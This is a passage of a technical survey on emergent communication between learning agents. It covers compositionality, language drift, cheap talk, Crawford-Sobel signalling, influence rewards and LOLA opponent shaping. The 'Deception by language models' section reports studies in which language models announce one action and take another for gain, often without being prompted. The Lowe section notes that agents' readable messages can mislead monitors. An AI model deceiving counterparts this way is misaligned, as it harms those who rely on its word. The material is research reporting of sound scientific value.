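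Compositional codes did tend to generalise when compositionality was measured by positional disentanglement. Among codes scoring above 0.5 on that measure, 90% reached at least 80% accuracy on new objects, compared with only 11% of codes with topographic similarity above 0.5. Topographic similarity, the field's usual measure, is therefore a poor guide to whether a code will generalise. It is an even weaker guide with photographs, where *Emergent Communication* (2022) finds that improvements in generalisation do not go with improvements in topographic similarity. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) finds significantly higher topographic similarity when the receiver picks from candidates (a referential game) than when it reconstructs the object, so Chaabouni and colleagues' results may not fully carry over to referential games.

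### Teaching the code to new receivers

Even if generalisation doesn't require compositional codes, the need to teach a language to newcomers may favour them. Chaabouni and colleagues froze trained senders and paired them with new receivers, which tended to learn more compositional codes faster. The rank correlation between compositionality and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design and about 0.35 for a different type of network.

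*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) turned this into a training method. The sender described each of 32 objects, which came in eight colours and four shapes, with two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the receiver chose among five candidates. Every 6,000 training steps, the researchers replaced the receiver with an untrained one, using 50 receivers in all. The sender had to teach its code from scratch each time, which favours codes that are quick to learn.

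Averaged over 1,000 runs, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. Both methods reached about 97% success. In one easily read code from the replacement runs, the first symbol gives the colour, and the second is almost always "g" for a square, "d" for a star, "b" for a triangle and "c" for a circle. But that code scored 0.97, far above the average, so replacement makes readable codes somewhat more likely but not typical.

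A larger audience did not strengthen the effect. When Li and Bowling replaced ten receivers one at a time, topographic similarity stayed around 0.56, but when they replaced all ten at once, it again reached 0.59. With staggered replacement, most of the audience has already learned the existing code at any given time, so the sender gains little by changing it.

### Signalling without listening

In a referential game, success is evidence of communication, because the receiver can identify the target only from the message. In games where agents also act on the world, they may do well for other reasons. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does.

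It seems natural to assume that agents would not signal unless someone listened. Lowe and colleagues tested this with two agents that played a new matrix game each round. Both saw the full payoff tables, which the program drew at random, then exchanged messages and acted simultaneously. To measure signalling, the researchers used speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

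Σ p(a, m) · log [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))]

The sum is zero if the message carries no information about the action. In games with two actions per player, it averaged 0.202, and one agent's messages clearly indicated its next move. The agents appeared to be telling each other their plans.

The researchers then trained agents whose messages were replaced with random ones before delivery, so that nothing an agent sent could influence its partner. Speaker consistency was 0.198, practically the same as with a working channel. In pairs trained with a working channel, they substituted every possible message and measured the change in the receiver's action probabilities. The message had almost no effect in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games.

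The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. As training taught those layers to separate situations by the best action, the messages came to reflect the same distinction by accident. Even when Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained, speaker consistency was 0.171, but it fell to 0.028 when they gave messages a separate network. The receivers could already predict their partner's move fairly well from the payoff tables, so they had little use for a message announcing it.

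Matching agents' messages to their behaviour can mislead anyone monitoring them, because a readable message may have no effect on what happens next. Cutting the channel after training isn't a reliable test either, because a network may fail on an empty channel just because the input is unfamiliar, even if the channel never carried useful information. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message and measuring the effect on the receiver.

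The same caution applies to the claim in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026) that invented codes are more efficient than readable ones. Two agents had to meet at a treasure on a five-by-five grid. They took 28.7 steps on average with a code of their own and 43.2 with a fixed code designed by a person. But each agent could see its own position and the treasure, so both could have walked there in at most eight steps without communicating. The gap may be due more to incomplete training than to the codes.

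### Language drift and the Facebook negotiators

Agents that start with a human language can also move away from it, which researchers call language drift. The best-known case made the news in the summer of 2017, when newspapers reported that Facebook had hurriedly shut down two chatbots that had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected and rejected the more alarming versions of the story, including an Australian broadcaster's talk of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

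The research behind the story trained agents to negotiate. According to Facebook's *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate*, the agents first learned to imitate human negotiators and then used reinforcement learning to get better deals. The research paper, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), reports that the language diverged from English when both agents kept learning, so the researchers trained one agent with a fixed partner that imitated a human. The best agent trained this way negotiated in English and did about as well as people.

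The language drifted because the reward depended on the deal and not on the wording. A new usage did not lower the agents' reward if both adapted to it. Gizmodo reported that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The team ended the conversation only because it wanted agents that could talk to people.

A fixed partner prevents drift because it understands only the language it learned from people. Another remedy is to keep teaching the agent human language while it plays. Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried this in 2016 by having their sender alternate between the referential game and naming objects in photographs. They then showed people the sender's word with a pair of pictures. Most of the pictures used in the test contained none of the objects the sender had learned to name. People picked the right picture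 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the sender's choices were apt, such as "dolphin" for a stretch of sea. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) lists later work that ties dialogue to images or retrains agents over successive generations.

Drift is also hard to measure. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), which uses Facebook's negotiation data, scores how human an agent's language is by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model of human text predicts it. Perplexity would catch "the the the the the", but it could miss two agents that exchange fluent English sentences after agreeing, in effect, that "hat" means "ball".

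Language models trained by reinforcement can drift from ordinary language even without a partner to communicate with. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by rewarding correct answers, mixed languages in its written reasoning and was hard to read. As in the Facebook experiment, the reward did not depend on whether people could follow the text. For R1-Zero's successor, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

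### Reading invented codes in 2026

One method from 2026 decodes finished codes, and another from the same year trains agents to develop readable ones. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates the decoding. Its program groups messages by an attribute of the picture, such as all the messages about circles, and looks for positions where the symbol never changes within the group. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in every message, since these carry no information. The remaining positions give a list of rules linking symbols to attributes.

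On simple drawings of two shapes, the program found that seven of the ten symbols in one sender's messages never changed. The other three indicated some of the shapes and whether they were filled in, but not their positions. This helps to explain why these agents identified only 24% to 36% of the targets, depending on how the network processed the images. On photographs of people, animals and round objects, agents succeeded about 95% of the time, but their messages had almost no topographic similarity. The program still found rules, but for one sender it took a combination of eight symbols to indicate a single fact, such as that someone was skateboarding. The method therefore gave clearer results for the agents that communicated less successfully. It also depends on people to label the attributes first, so it can't discover that a code is about something nobody labelled.

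*CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) gets better results with a different, two-stage training method. In the first stage, the sender sees several targets that share one attribute, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and has to convey that attribute. It chooses its words from a codebook, a fixed-size list of learned vectors. In the second stage, it combines these words to describe objects with several attributes.

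On a synthetic dataset with five attributes per object, the agents identified every target in new combinations, and each word matched one human concept exactly. Without the first stage, accuracy was 25%. The shared targets were essential, because the match between words and concepts fell almost to chance when the sender saw only one target in the first stage. The method reached 99% accuracy on images of coloured shapes, again with a perfect match, and 81% on pairs of handwritten digits. Results on real photographs were weaker.

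Another test used objects encoded as QR codes, where no part of the image corresponds to a single attribute. The agents reached 98% accuracy without the first stage and 95% with it, but in both cases the words barely matched the concepts. Carmeli and colleagues also chose the concepts in advance and set the vocabulary size and message length to fit them, so the agents learned a human classification of the objects rather than inventing one that people could then understand.

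People can therefore read invented codes quite well in small worlds whose attributes they already know, especially if they design the training to make the codes readable. When agents learn freely from photographs, successful codes remain mostly unreadable. Even a complete dictionary from these methods would relate messages only to what the sender saw. To find out how the receiver interprets the messages, researchers still have to alter them and observe how it responds, as Chaabouni and colleagues did by scrambling symbols.

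## Communication between agents whose interests conflict

In a referential game, the sender and receiver succeed or fail together, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied a setting where agents' interests could conflict, with pairs of agents dividing a pool of items. They compared selfish agents, which each sought their own reward, with prosocial agents, which both received the sum of the two rewards.

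### The item-splitting game

Each game starts with up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent has a private value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The agents take turns, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposed split. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the agent that moved first could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept. The researchers therefore drew the limit at random, between four and ten.

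The agents had two possible channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the split the other was proposing, and a proposal was binding if accepted. The linguistic channel carried strings of symbols with no initial meaning. These messages were non-binding ("cheap talk"), so an agent could send one thing and propose another. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals that determined the split, but could not see each other's.

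In one game between selfish agents using the proposal channel, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Each pepper, cherry and strawberry was worth 8, 7 and 1 points to agent A, and 8, 3 and 2 to agent B. A asked for three peppers and four cherries, and B replied by asking for four peppers and one cherry. Accepting B's offer would give A 37 points and B 35, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

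Cao and colleagues scored each pair by its total reward as a fraction of the most it could have earned, averaged over 20 training runs:

| Open channels | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Binding proposals | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Cheap talk | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents benefited from binding proposals, with each getting more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it, but they did not benefit from cheap talk. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and they proposed taking every item, so one of them ended up with the whole pool. Their score of 0.75 is weak, because the measure ignores fairness and giving everything to one agent already achieves nearly three quarters of the maximum. An item is worth 5 on average to a random agent and about 6.8 to whichever of two agents values it more.

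Prosocial agents did best with cheap talk. To see what they were communicating, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the agents' private values from their messages. It got 81% of B's values right but only 26% of A's, where random guessing would get about 20%. B told A its values, and A worked out the best split. For selfish pairs, the network got 25% and 21%.

Still, the shared reward made more difference than the channel. Prosocial agents scored 0.95 with no channel, perhaps because an agent can earn most of the available reward by claiming the items it values above average and leaving the rest. Opening both channels gave a worse result than cheap talk alone. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents settle for proposals, which already have a meaning and are much easier to learn.

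In another experiment, researchers trained one agent with a community of ten and tested it against the community's prosocial members. A selfish agent that moved first and used proposals got 0.81 of its maximum reward when only one of the ten was prosocial. When the agents had name tags, it got 0.96, because it could learn which partner was generous and ask that one for more.

### When a receiver should ignore the message

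Suppose a seller knows whether an item is good or bad, and both are equally likely. The seller earns 1 from any sale. The buyer gains 1 by buying a good item, loses 2 by buying a bad one and gets 0 by not buying. If the seller told the truth, the buyer would buy only good items, and each would average 0.5. But a buyer that trusts the word "good" gives the seller a reason to say it every time. The buyer would then average

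0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

The buyer does better by ignoring the seller and never buying, which leaves both with nothing. The seller would gain from being believed but cannot earn that belief with words alone.

If the seller had to pay a penalty of 2 whenever it sold a bad item as good, lying would lose it 1 and the buyer could trust it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk from signalling, in which a message is credible because it is costly. Messages can also become credible without a direct penalty, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation, repeated interaction and a record of reliable behaviour among the possible reasons. Cao and colleagues suspect that their selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a liar. This is consistent with an experiment by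 Crandall and colleagues, described by Lazaridou and Baroni, in which people and machines playing repeated games rarely cooperated without cheap talk and cooperated more with it. However, the machines' messages were scripted rather than learned.

### Crawford and Sobel's result

In a zero-sum game, where the players' interests are completely opposed, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as "babbling", in which messages carry no information (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). Most conflicts of interest are only partial, and Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes communication in those cases.

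In the standard example, the sender sees a number θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses a number a. Their payoffs are

receiver: −(a − θ)²

sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants to choose a number equal to θ, and the sender wants that number to be higher by b, the bias. Exact, honest reporting can't last if b is above zero. If the receiver believed the reports, the sender would add b to each one, and the receiver would learn to subtract it.

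A vague report can last. Suppose the sender says only whether θ is below or above some boundary x. The receiver's best choices are the midpoints of the two intervals, x/2 and (1 + x)/2. For the code to be stable, a sender that sees exactly x must be indifferent between the two messages, so the number it wants, x + b, has to lie halfway between the receiver's two choices:

x + b = (2x + 1)/4, so x = ½ − 2b

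With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 if the sender says "below" and 0.65 if it says "above". A sender that sees 0.25 would like the receiver to choose 0.35. It can't exaggerate slightly, because its only other message is "above". That would lead the receiver to choose 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so the sender tells the truth.

The same reasoning gives the most informative stable code for any bias. The last column shows how much of the variance in θ, the receiver's initial uncertainty, the message removes:

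| Bias b | Most informative stable code | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact value | 100% |
| 0.02 | Five intervals | 92% |
| 0.1 | Two intervals | 63% |
| 0.2 | Two intervals | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | Babbling | 0% |

Crawford and Sobel found that communication is more informative when preferences are more similar, and a moderate conflict still leaves room for a coarse code. Cao and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as a reason to expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. Two negotiators who both want a deal but value different items have much in common, so theory did not require the selfish agents to fail to communicate.

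### Communication in partly competitive games

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, challenged the conclusion that selfish agents can't learn to communicate. They used a simple sender-receiver game with an adjustable degree of conflict, rather than comparing fully selfish agents with fully prosocial ones in a complicated negotiation. The receiver picks a point on a circle, and the two agents' targets are separated by a fixed angle. The agents want the same thing at 0° and opposite things at 180°.

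Agents trained with standard methods communicated when their interests partly conflicted. They communicated less as the angle between their targets grew, and communication faded at about 120°. Geometry partly explains why it persisted to such a wide angle. A receiver with no information misses each target by 90° on average. If the sender reveals everything and the receiver goes straight to its own target, it misses the sender's target by the angle between the two. A sender therefore gains by being honest even with a completely selfish receiver, as long as that angle is below 90°. Above 90°, both can still gain, but only if the receiver ends up between the two targets.

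Noukhovitch and colleagues also separate communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, in which one gains at the other's expense. In the partly competitive games with discrete symbols, senders mostly informed receivers. When the messages were continuous, the receiver manipulated the sender by exploiting the information it sent.

They then returned to the item-splitting game, where they could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for the linguistic channel and found that agent A learned to hide its proposals. They concluded that communication emerges only if both agents gain from it. After they changed the rule for ending a game, selfish agents did learn to communicate, so the earlier failure seems to have been due partly to the rules and not to selfishness alone.

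### A sender that never stops exaggerating

Crawford and Sobel's codes are equilibria, and learning agents may never reach one. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaced the sender in the θ game with a Q-learning program that chose one of 21 messages for each of 21 possible values. The receiver did not have to learn, because it always knew the sender's current policy and chose the best response to it.

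With no bias, the sender learned an informative code even when it started by babbling. In 1,000 runs, its messages removed between 98.0% and 99.5% of the receiver's uncertainty. This task is much easier than the one RIAL agents face, because the receiver immediately understands any new code and only the sender has to learn.

Calvano and colleagues prove that a biased sender never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same vague message for all high values and kept changing which messages it sent for the rest. A sender that sees 0.3 and wants the receiver to choose 0.4 learns to send whatever it usually sends for 0.4. The same happens at every step up the scale, so each message gradually comes to mean a lower value. Eventually the sender sends the lowest message only by accident, so the receiver treats that message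 as uninformative and chooses a number near the middle. This makes the message attractive to the sender for middling values, and the cycle starts again.

Despite this constant inflation, both agents did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the original game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* argues that an informative code will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. No single code survived here, but the code in use at any moment was still informative.

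The result depends heavily on how quickly the receiver adapts. It discounts each exaggeration as soon as the sender adopts it, so the sender never fools it for long. Calvano and colleagues expect less informative outcomes if the receiver learns more slowly than the sender. A slow receiver would also keep acting on what the messages used to mean, so the sender would benefit from exaggerating.

### Rewarding influence

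If selfish agents don't discover a use for the channel, a designer can pay them to use it. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward for changing what others do:

total reward = α · environmental reward + β · influence

To calculate its influence, an agent considers what the other agent would probably have done if it had sent a different message (or taken a different action) in exactly the same situation. It averages over the alternatives, weighted by how likely it was to choose each, to get the other agent's behaviour without knowledge of the message. Influence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities with the message, p, and the averaged ones, q:

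influence = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

Suppose a listener goes north with probability 0.8 after hearing "A" and 0.2 after hearing "B", and the speaker sends each half the time. The average is 0.5, so sending "A" earns

0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

If the listener ignored the message, p and q would be the same and the influence would be zero.

Jaques and colleagues tested this in two sequential social dilemmas, which spread the choice between cooperating and defecting over many moves in a simulated world. In both games, agents earn reward by collecting apples. In Cleanup, someone has to clean a river for apples to grow, and in Harvest, the group has to avoid exhausting the supply. For most of training in both games, agents trained to send influential messages earned more reward as a group than agents with the same channel but no influence reward. In a version without a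 message channel, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements showed others whether there were apples outside their view.

At first, the calculation required access to the other agents' networks. In a later experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used these predictions to estimate its influence on them. These agents also outperformed ordinary ones, so the method does not need centralised training.

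The formula measures the size of an effect but not whether it was good for anyone. In the example, the speaker earns 0.19 whether the listener finds apples in the north or walks away from them. Noukhovitch and colleagues object to influence as a measure of communication for this reason. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent could influence others harmfully through its actions, but they argue that messages are safer because the listener can ignore them. The listener is trained only on reward from the environment, so it should keep responding to a message only if doing so increases that reward.

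They offer some evidence for this. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the more others influenced an agent, the more it tended to earn, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They add that over repeated encounters a speaker that lies will lose influence, but that this may not protect a listener in a single encounter.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A listener learns whether messages are worth following on average. If messages are right four times out of five, the listener may well benefit from following them, and a speaker could mislead it the fifth time without losing much influence. The experiment also gave speakers little reason to mislead listeners. In Cleanup, messages worked best when α was zero for the part of the network that chose them, so that part was not trained to gain apples at the listener's expense. The results show that rewarding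 influence can get agents to use a channel, but they are weaker evidence about a speaker that benefits from being misunderstood.

### Deception by language models

Language models can deceive from the start because they don't first have to agree on what words mean. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception in cheap-talk games as announcing one action, taking another and benefiting from the mismatch. This definition excludes mistakes and broken promises that help only the other player.

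*Evolving Deception* (2026) measured deception by models bidding for contracts, before any further learning from the results. In single-round bidding, the models' deception rates were above 84% even when their instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made them fabricate more, raising GPT-5's deception density score from 0.64 to 0.78, but did not help them win. In bidding over several rounds, strong models from one group won 80% of the time without explicit permission and 66% with it, while their deception density rose from 0.36 to 0.62. These figures suggest that if such models went on to learn from wins and losses, reward could favour fewer, better-chosen lies over honesty.

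## LOLA, an agent that differentiates through its opponent's next update

Jaques and colleagues gave agents an influence reward for changing what others do next. An agent also influences others more slowly, because they learn from its behaviour. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues introduced a learning rule based on this slower influence, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent calculates its opponent's next update and how that update depends on the agent's own policy, then changes that policy so that the update will benefit the agent more.

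### Deriving the rule

The naive update, θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂), leaves out the opponent's own update. If the opponent is a naive learner with learning rate η, its step will be

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

A LOLA agent therefore tries to raise its return against the opponent as it will be after this step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, a first-order expansion gives a good approximation:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

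The last term takes each change in the opponent's parameters, multiplies it by the effect of that change on agent 1's return, and adds up the results.

Agent 1 now needs the derivative of this expression with respect to its own parameters. θ₁ appears in three places: in V₁, in ∇₂V₁, and in Δθ₂, because the opponent's gradient depends on the policy it faces. The derivative therefore has three parts:

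| Part | Formula | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | ∇₁V₁ | The opponent as it is now |
| Prediction | (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₁ | The opponent after its step, with the step taken as given |
| Shaping | η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ | The effect of agent 1's policy on the step |

Foerster and colleagues left out the prediction part to concentrate on shaping, which gives the LOLA rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

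OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) explains the extra term with two agents, Alice and Bob. The first factor, ∇₂V₁, is the effect of a change in Bob's policy on Alice's return. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, is the effect of a change in Alice's policy on Bob's learning step. It contains Bob's return, V₂, because Bob learns to increase his own return. The product is large when Alice has a lot to gain from a change in Bob's policy and can strongly influence that change.

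### Predicting a step and shaping it

A stripped-down prisoner's dilemma shows why the shaping term matters. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round, regardless of what has happened. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability y if it defected. Agent 1 then cooperates in a share qx + (1 − q)y of all rounds, and without discounting the average rewards are

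V₁ = −2 − [qx + (1 − q)y] + 2q

V₂ = −2 − q + 2[qx + (1 − q)y]

Let x, y and q all start at 0.5. The three parts of agent 1's gradient are:

| Part | Effect on x | Effect on y |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prediction | +η | −η |
| Shaping | +4η | −4η |

A naive agent lowers both probabilities, because cooperating reduces its payoff and it computes its gradient with q held fixed. Agent 2 also learns to defect, since its cooperation doesn't affect what agent 1 does.

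Adding the prediction doesn't help. Agent 1 now predicts that agent 2 will cooperate less often. That leaves fewer occasions to return cooperation, so a high x reduces agent 1's payoff by less. But it still reduces the payoff, and it brings no benefit to offset that. Even if agent 1 predicts q perfectly, its gradient for x is minus the predicted q, which can never be positive.

Shaping adds 4η to agent 1's gradient for x, because raising x by one unit adds 2 to agent 2's gradient towards cooperation, and agent 1 gains 2 for each unit increase in q. It subtracts the same amount from the gradient for y. Under the LOLA rule, y therefore falls, and x rises as long as η is above one eighth, so agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat. By the formula for V₂, agent 2's own gradient is 2(x − y) − 1, which points towards cooperation once x exceeds y by more than one half.

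In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), Letcher, Foerster and colleagues compared LOLA in the full game with LookAhead, their name for an older method by Zhang and Lesser that predicts the opponent's step without trying to affect it. LookAhead agents mostly defected, while LOLA agents played tit-for-tat.

The shaping term favours any change in agent 1's policy that makes the opponent's next step more profitable for agent 1. Nothing in the term favours fairness, so the opponent may end up with the smaller share. Letcher and colleagues also point out that an opponent updating at the same moment cannot see agent 1's new policy until the following update, so its response comes one step later than LOLA assumes.

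### Two LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues first tested the rule on memory-one policies, which consist of five probabilities. Two such policies determine how likely each of the four outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD) is to follow any other. If the matrix P holds these probabilities, p₀ the probabilities of the four opening outcomes and r₁ agent 1's payoffs, the expected return is

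V₁ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r₁

The inverse matrix sums over infinitely many discounted rounds. This formula lets a computer calculate all the derivatives exactly, so the experiment tests the rule without sampling error.

Across 50 training runs at γ = 0.96, pairs of LOLA agents scored 81.0% on a measure of tit-for-tat play and averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Pairs of naive learners scored 20.8% and averaged −1.98. The researchers had not expected LOLA agents to rediscover tit-for-tat, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

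The 20.8% may be the share of situations in which both agents respond as tit-for-tat would, rather than the share of naive pairs that learned tit-for-tat. If a fifth of the pairs had learned it and the rest had defected, the average reward would have been about −1.8. Two agents that always defect both match tit-for-tat in only one of the five situations, after mutual defection, so they would score 20% without any reciprocity.

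The learned probabilities are clearer. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, repeated the experiment with an equivalent payoff table and tuned learning rates. Their averages over 20 runs, with the agent's own last move first, were:

| Learning rule | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
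| LOLA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA row is exactly tit-for-tat. These agents stored each probability as a separate parameter, and Zhao and colleagues found LOLA much less reliable with neural networks. They also found that naive learners can reach tit-for-tat if they start close enough to it, but never did so from nearly random policies. LOLA always moved from such policies towards one that cooperates only after the opponent has cooperated, provided that η was large enough. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original rewards almost exactly in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, with −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learning.

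### Estimating the shaping term from play

In most games there is no formula for the return, so agents have to estimate derivatives from sampled episodes. The naive gradient comes from the ordinary policy-gradient method. For the second derivative in the shaping term, Foerster and colleagues use

∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[Σₜ γᵗ r₂,ₜ · (Σ ∇₁ log π₁) (Σ ∇₂ log π₂)ᵀ]

where r₂,ₜ is agent 2's reward at step t and the inner sums run over each agent's actions up to that step. The estimate links each of agent 2's rewards to combinations of earlier moves by both players. If agent 2 tends to do well after it cooperates and agent 1 then returns the favour, the estimate shows that a more reciprocal agent 1 would strengthen agent 2's gradient towards cooperation.

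This estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because it multiplies two sums of random quantities. Foerster and colleagues used 4,000 episodes for each update. LOLA agents then scored 66.4% on the tit-for-tat measure with an average reward of −1.17, compared with 20.0% and −1.98 for naive learners. The LOLA agents still cooperated most of the time, but their rewards varied more from run to run than with exact derivatives.

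A better estimator reduces the amount of data LOLA needs. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) simulates the opponent's update and differentiates through the whole simulation instead of using the first-order expansion. With 64 episodes per update, agents using the original estimator did not learn stably, while LOLA-DiCE reproduced the cooperative result. LOLA-DiCE can also simulate several opponent updates in a row.

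### Matching pennies

Foerster and colleagues also tried matching pennies, a game with no room for cooperation. Each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins 1 point from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time.

Naive learners miss this equilibrium even when they start near it. Let h₁ and h₂ be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. In a single round, the expected payoff is 4h₁h₂ for the player who wants a match and −4h₁h₂ for the other, so the naive updates are

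h₁ ← h₁ + 4δh₂

h₂ ← h₂ − 4δh₁

The first player chases the second, and the second moves away from the first. They circle the equilibrium and drift outwards because each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + 16δ²). At δ = 0.05, the distance grows by about 2% per step. Letcher and colleagues use a game of the same form to show that naive learning can fail to converge.

The shaping term is −16ηh₁ for the first player and −16ηh₂ for the second, which pulls both back towards equal odds. With η also at 0.05, the distance shrinks by about 2% per step instead of growing. This fits Foerster and colleagues' explanation that a player who leans towards heads to exploit an opponent earns more now but also teaches the opponent to exploit that lean.

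In 50 runs of the repeated game with exact derivatives, LOLA agents scored 98.8% on a measure of equilibrium play and naive learners scored 0%. Because the game is zero-sum, the average reward was zero for both methods, but its standard deviation was 0.02 for LOLA and 0.37 for naive learning. With sampled episodes, the equilibrium scores were 93.2% for LOLA and 13.2% for naive learning.

### Tournaments against other learners

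An agent that plays well against a copy of itself may not do well against other methods, so Foerster and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament in which each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA faced two forms of Q-learning, policy hill-climbing, and WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning or losing. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

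The other methods were fairly easy to beat. They and their settings came from a 2002 paper, and none was designed to shape its opponent's learning. LOLA also used exact derivatives, which require knowing the opponent's policy and payoffs.

Lee and colleagues ran a harder tournament, with several newer shaping methods and a version of LOLA that had to infer its opponents' policies from their moves. For the prisoner's dilemma, they used the more common payoff table, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. LOLA came second of nine, averaging 1.96 points per round, while Lee and colleagues' own method won with 2.18. LOLA did well against a naive learner, earning 2.90 to the learner's 2.60. But against five of the other shaping methods it earned only 1.31 to 1.77, closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to the payoff for mutual cooperation.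 In matching pennies it came sixth of seven and lost to every opponent, although two of the losses were by only 0.02 points per round.

LOLA's strength in the prisoner's dilemma thus depends partly on its opponents responding to incentives roughly as it predicts. Some of the newer methods in this tournament were trained in advance to exploit learners, and LOLA has no particular defence against them.

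### The Coin Game

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects with a single move. The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, spreads that choice over many moves. A red agent and a blue agent walk around a small grid with one red or blue coin at a random position. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A new coin then appears.

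If a share s of the coins goes to the agent of the matching colour, the pair earns on average

1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1

points per coin. Two greedy agents that pick up whatever they can reach have s = 0.5 and earn nothing overall. If each leaves the other's coins alone, they earn 1 point per coin, but either could gain by taking a few extra. The agents have to learn what counts as cooperation as well as whether to cooperate, and they have to recognise it from the other agent's movements.

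Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a recurrent neural network and trained each kind of pair ten times. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, which gives the pair about 0.6 points per coin by the formula above.

The third kind of pair had to manage without such access. These agents used opponent modelling, in which an agent fits a network to the moves it has seen:

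θ̂₂ = the parameters that make agent 2's observed actions most likely

It then uses this estimate in place of θ₂ in the LOLA rule, and keeps refitting it to recent play because the opponent keeps changing. With opponent modelling, about 60% of the coins matched the colour of the agent that took them. Collecting coins indiscriminately gives 50%, so the agents cooperated only modestly, which was worth about 0.2 points per coin.

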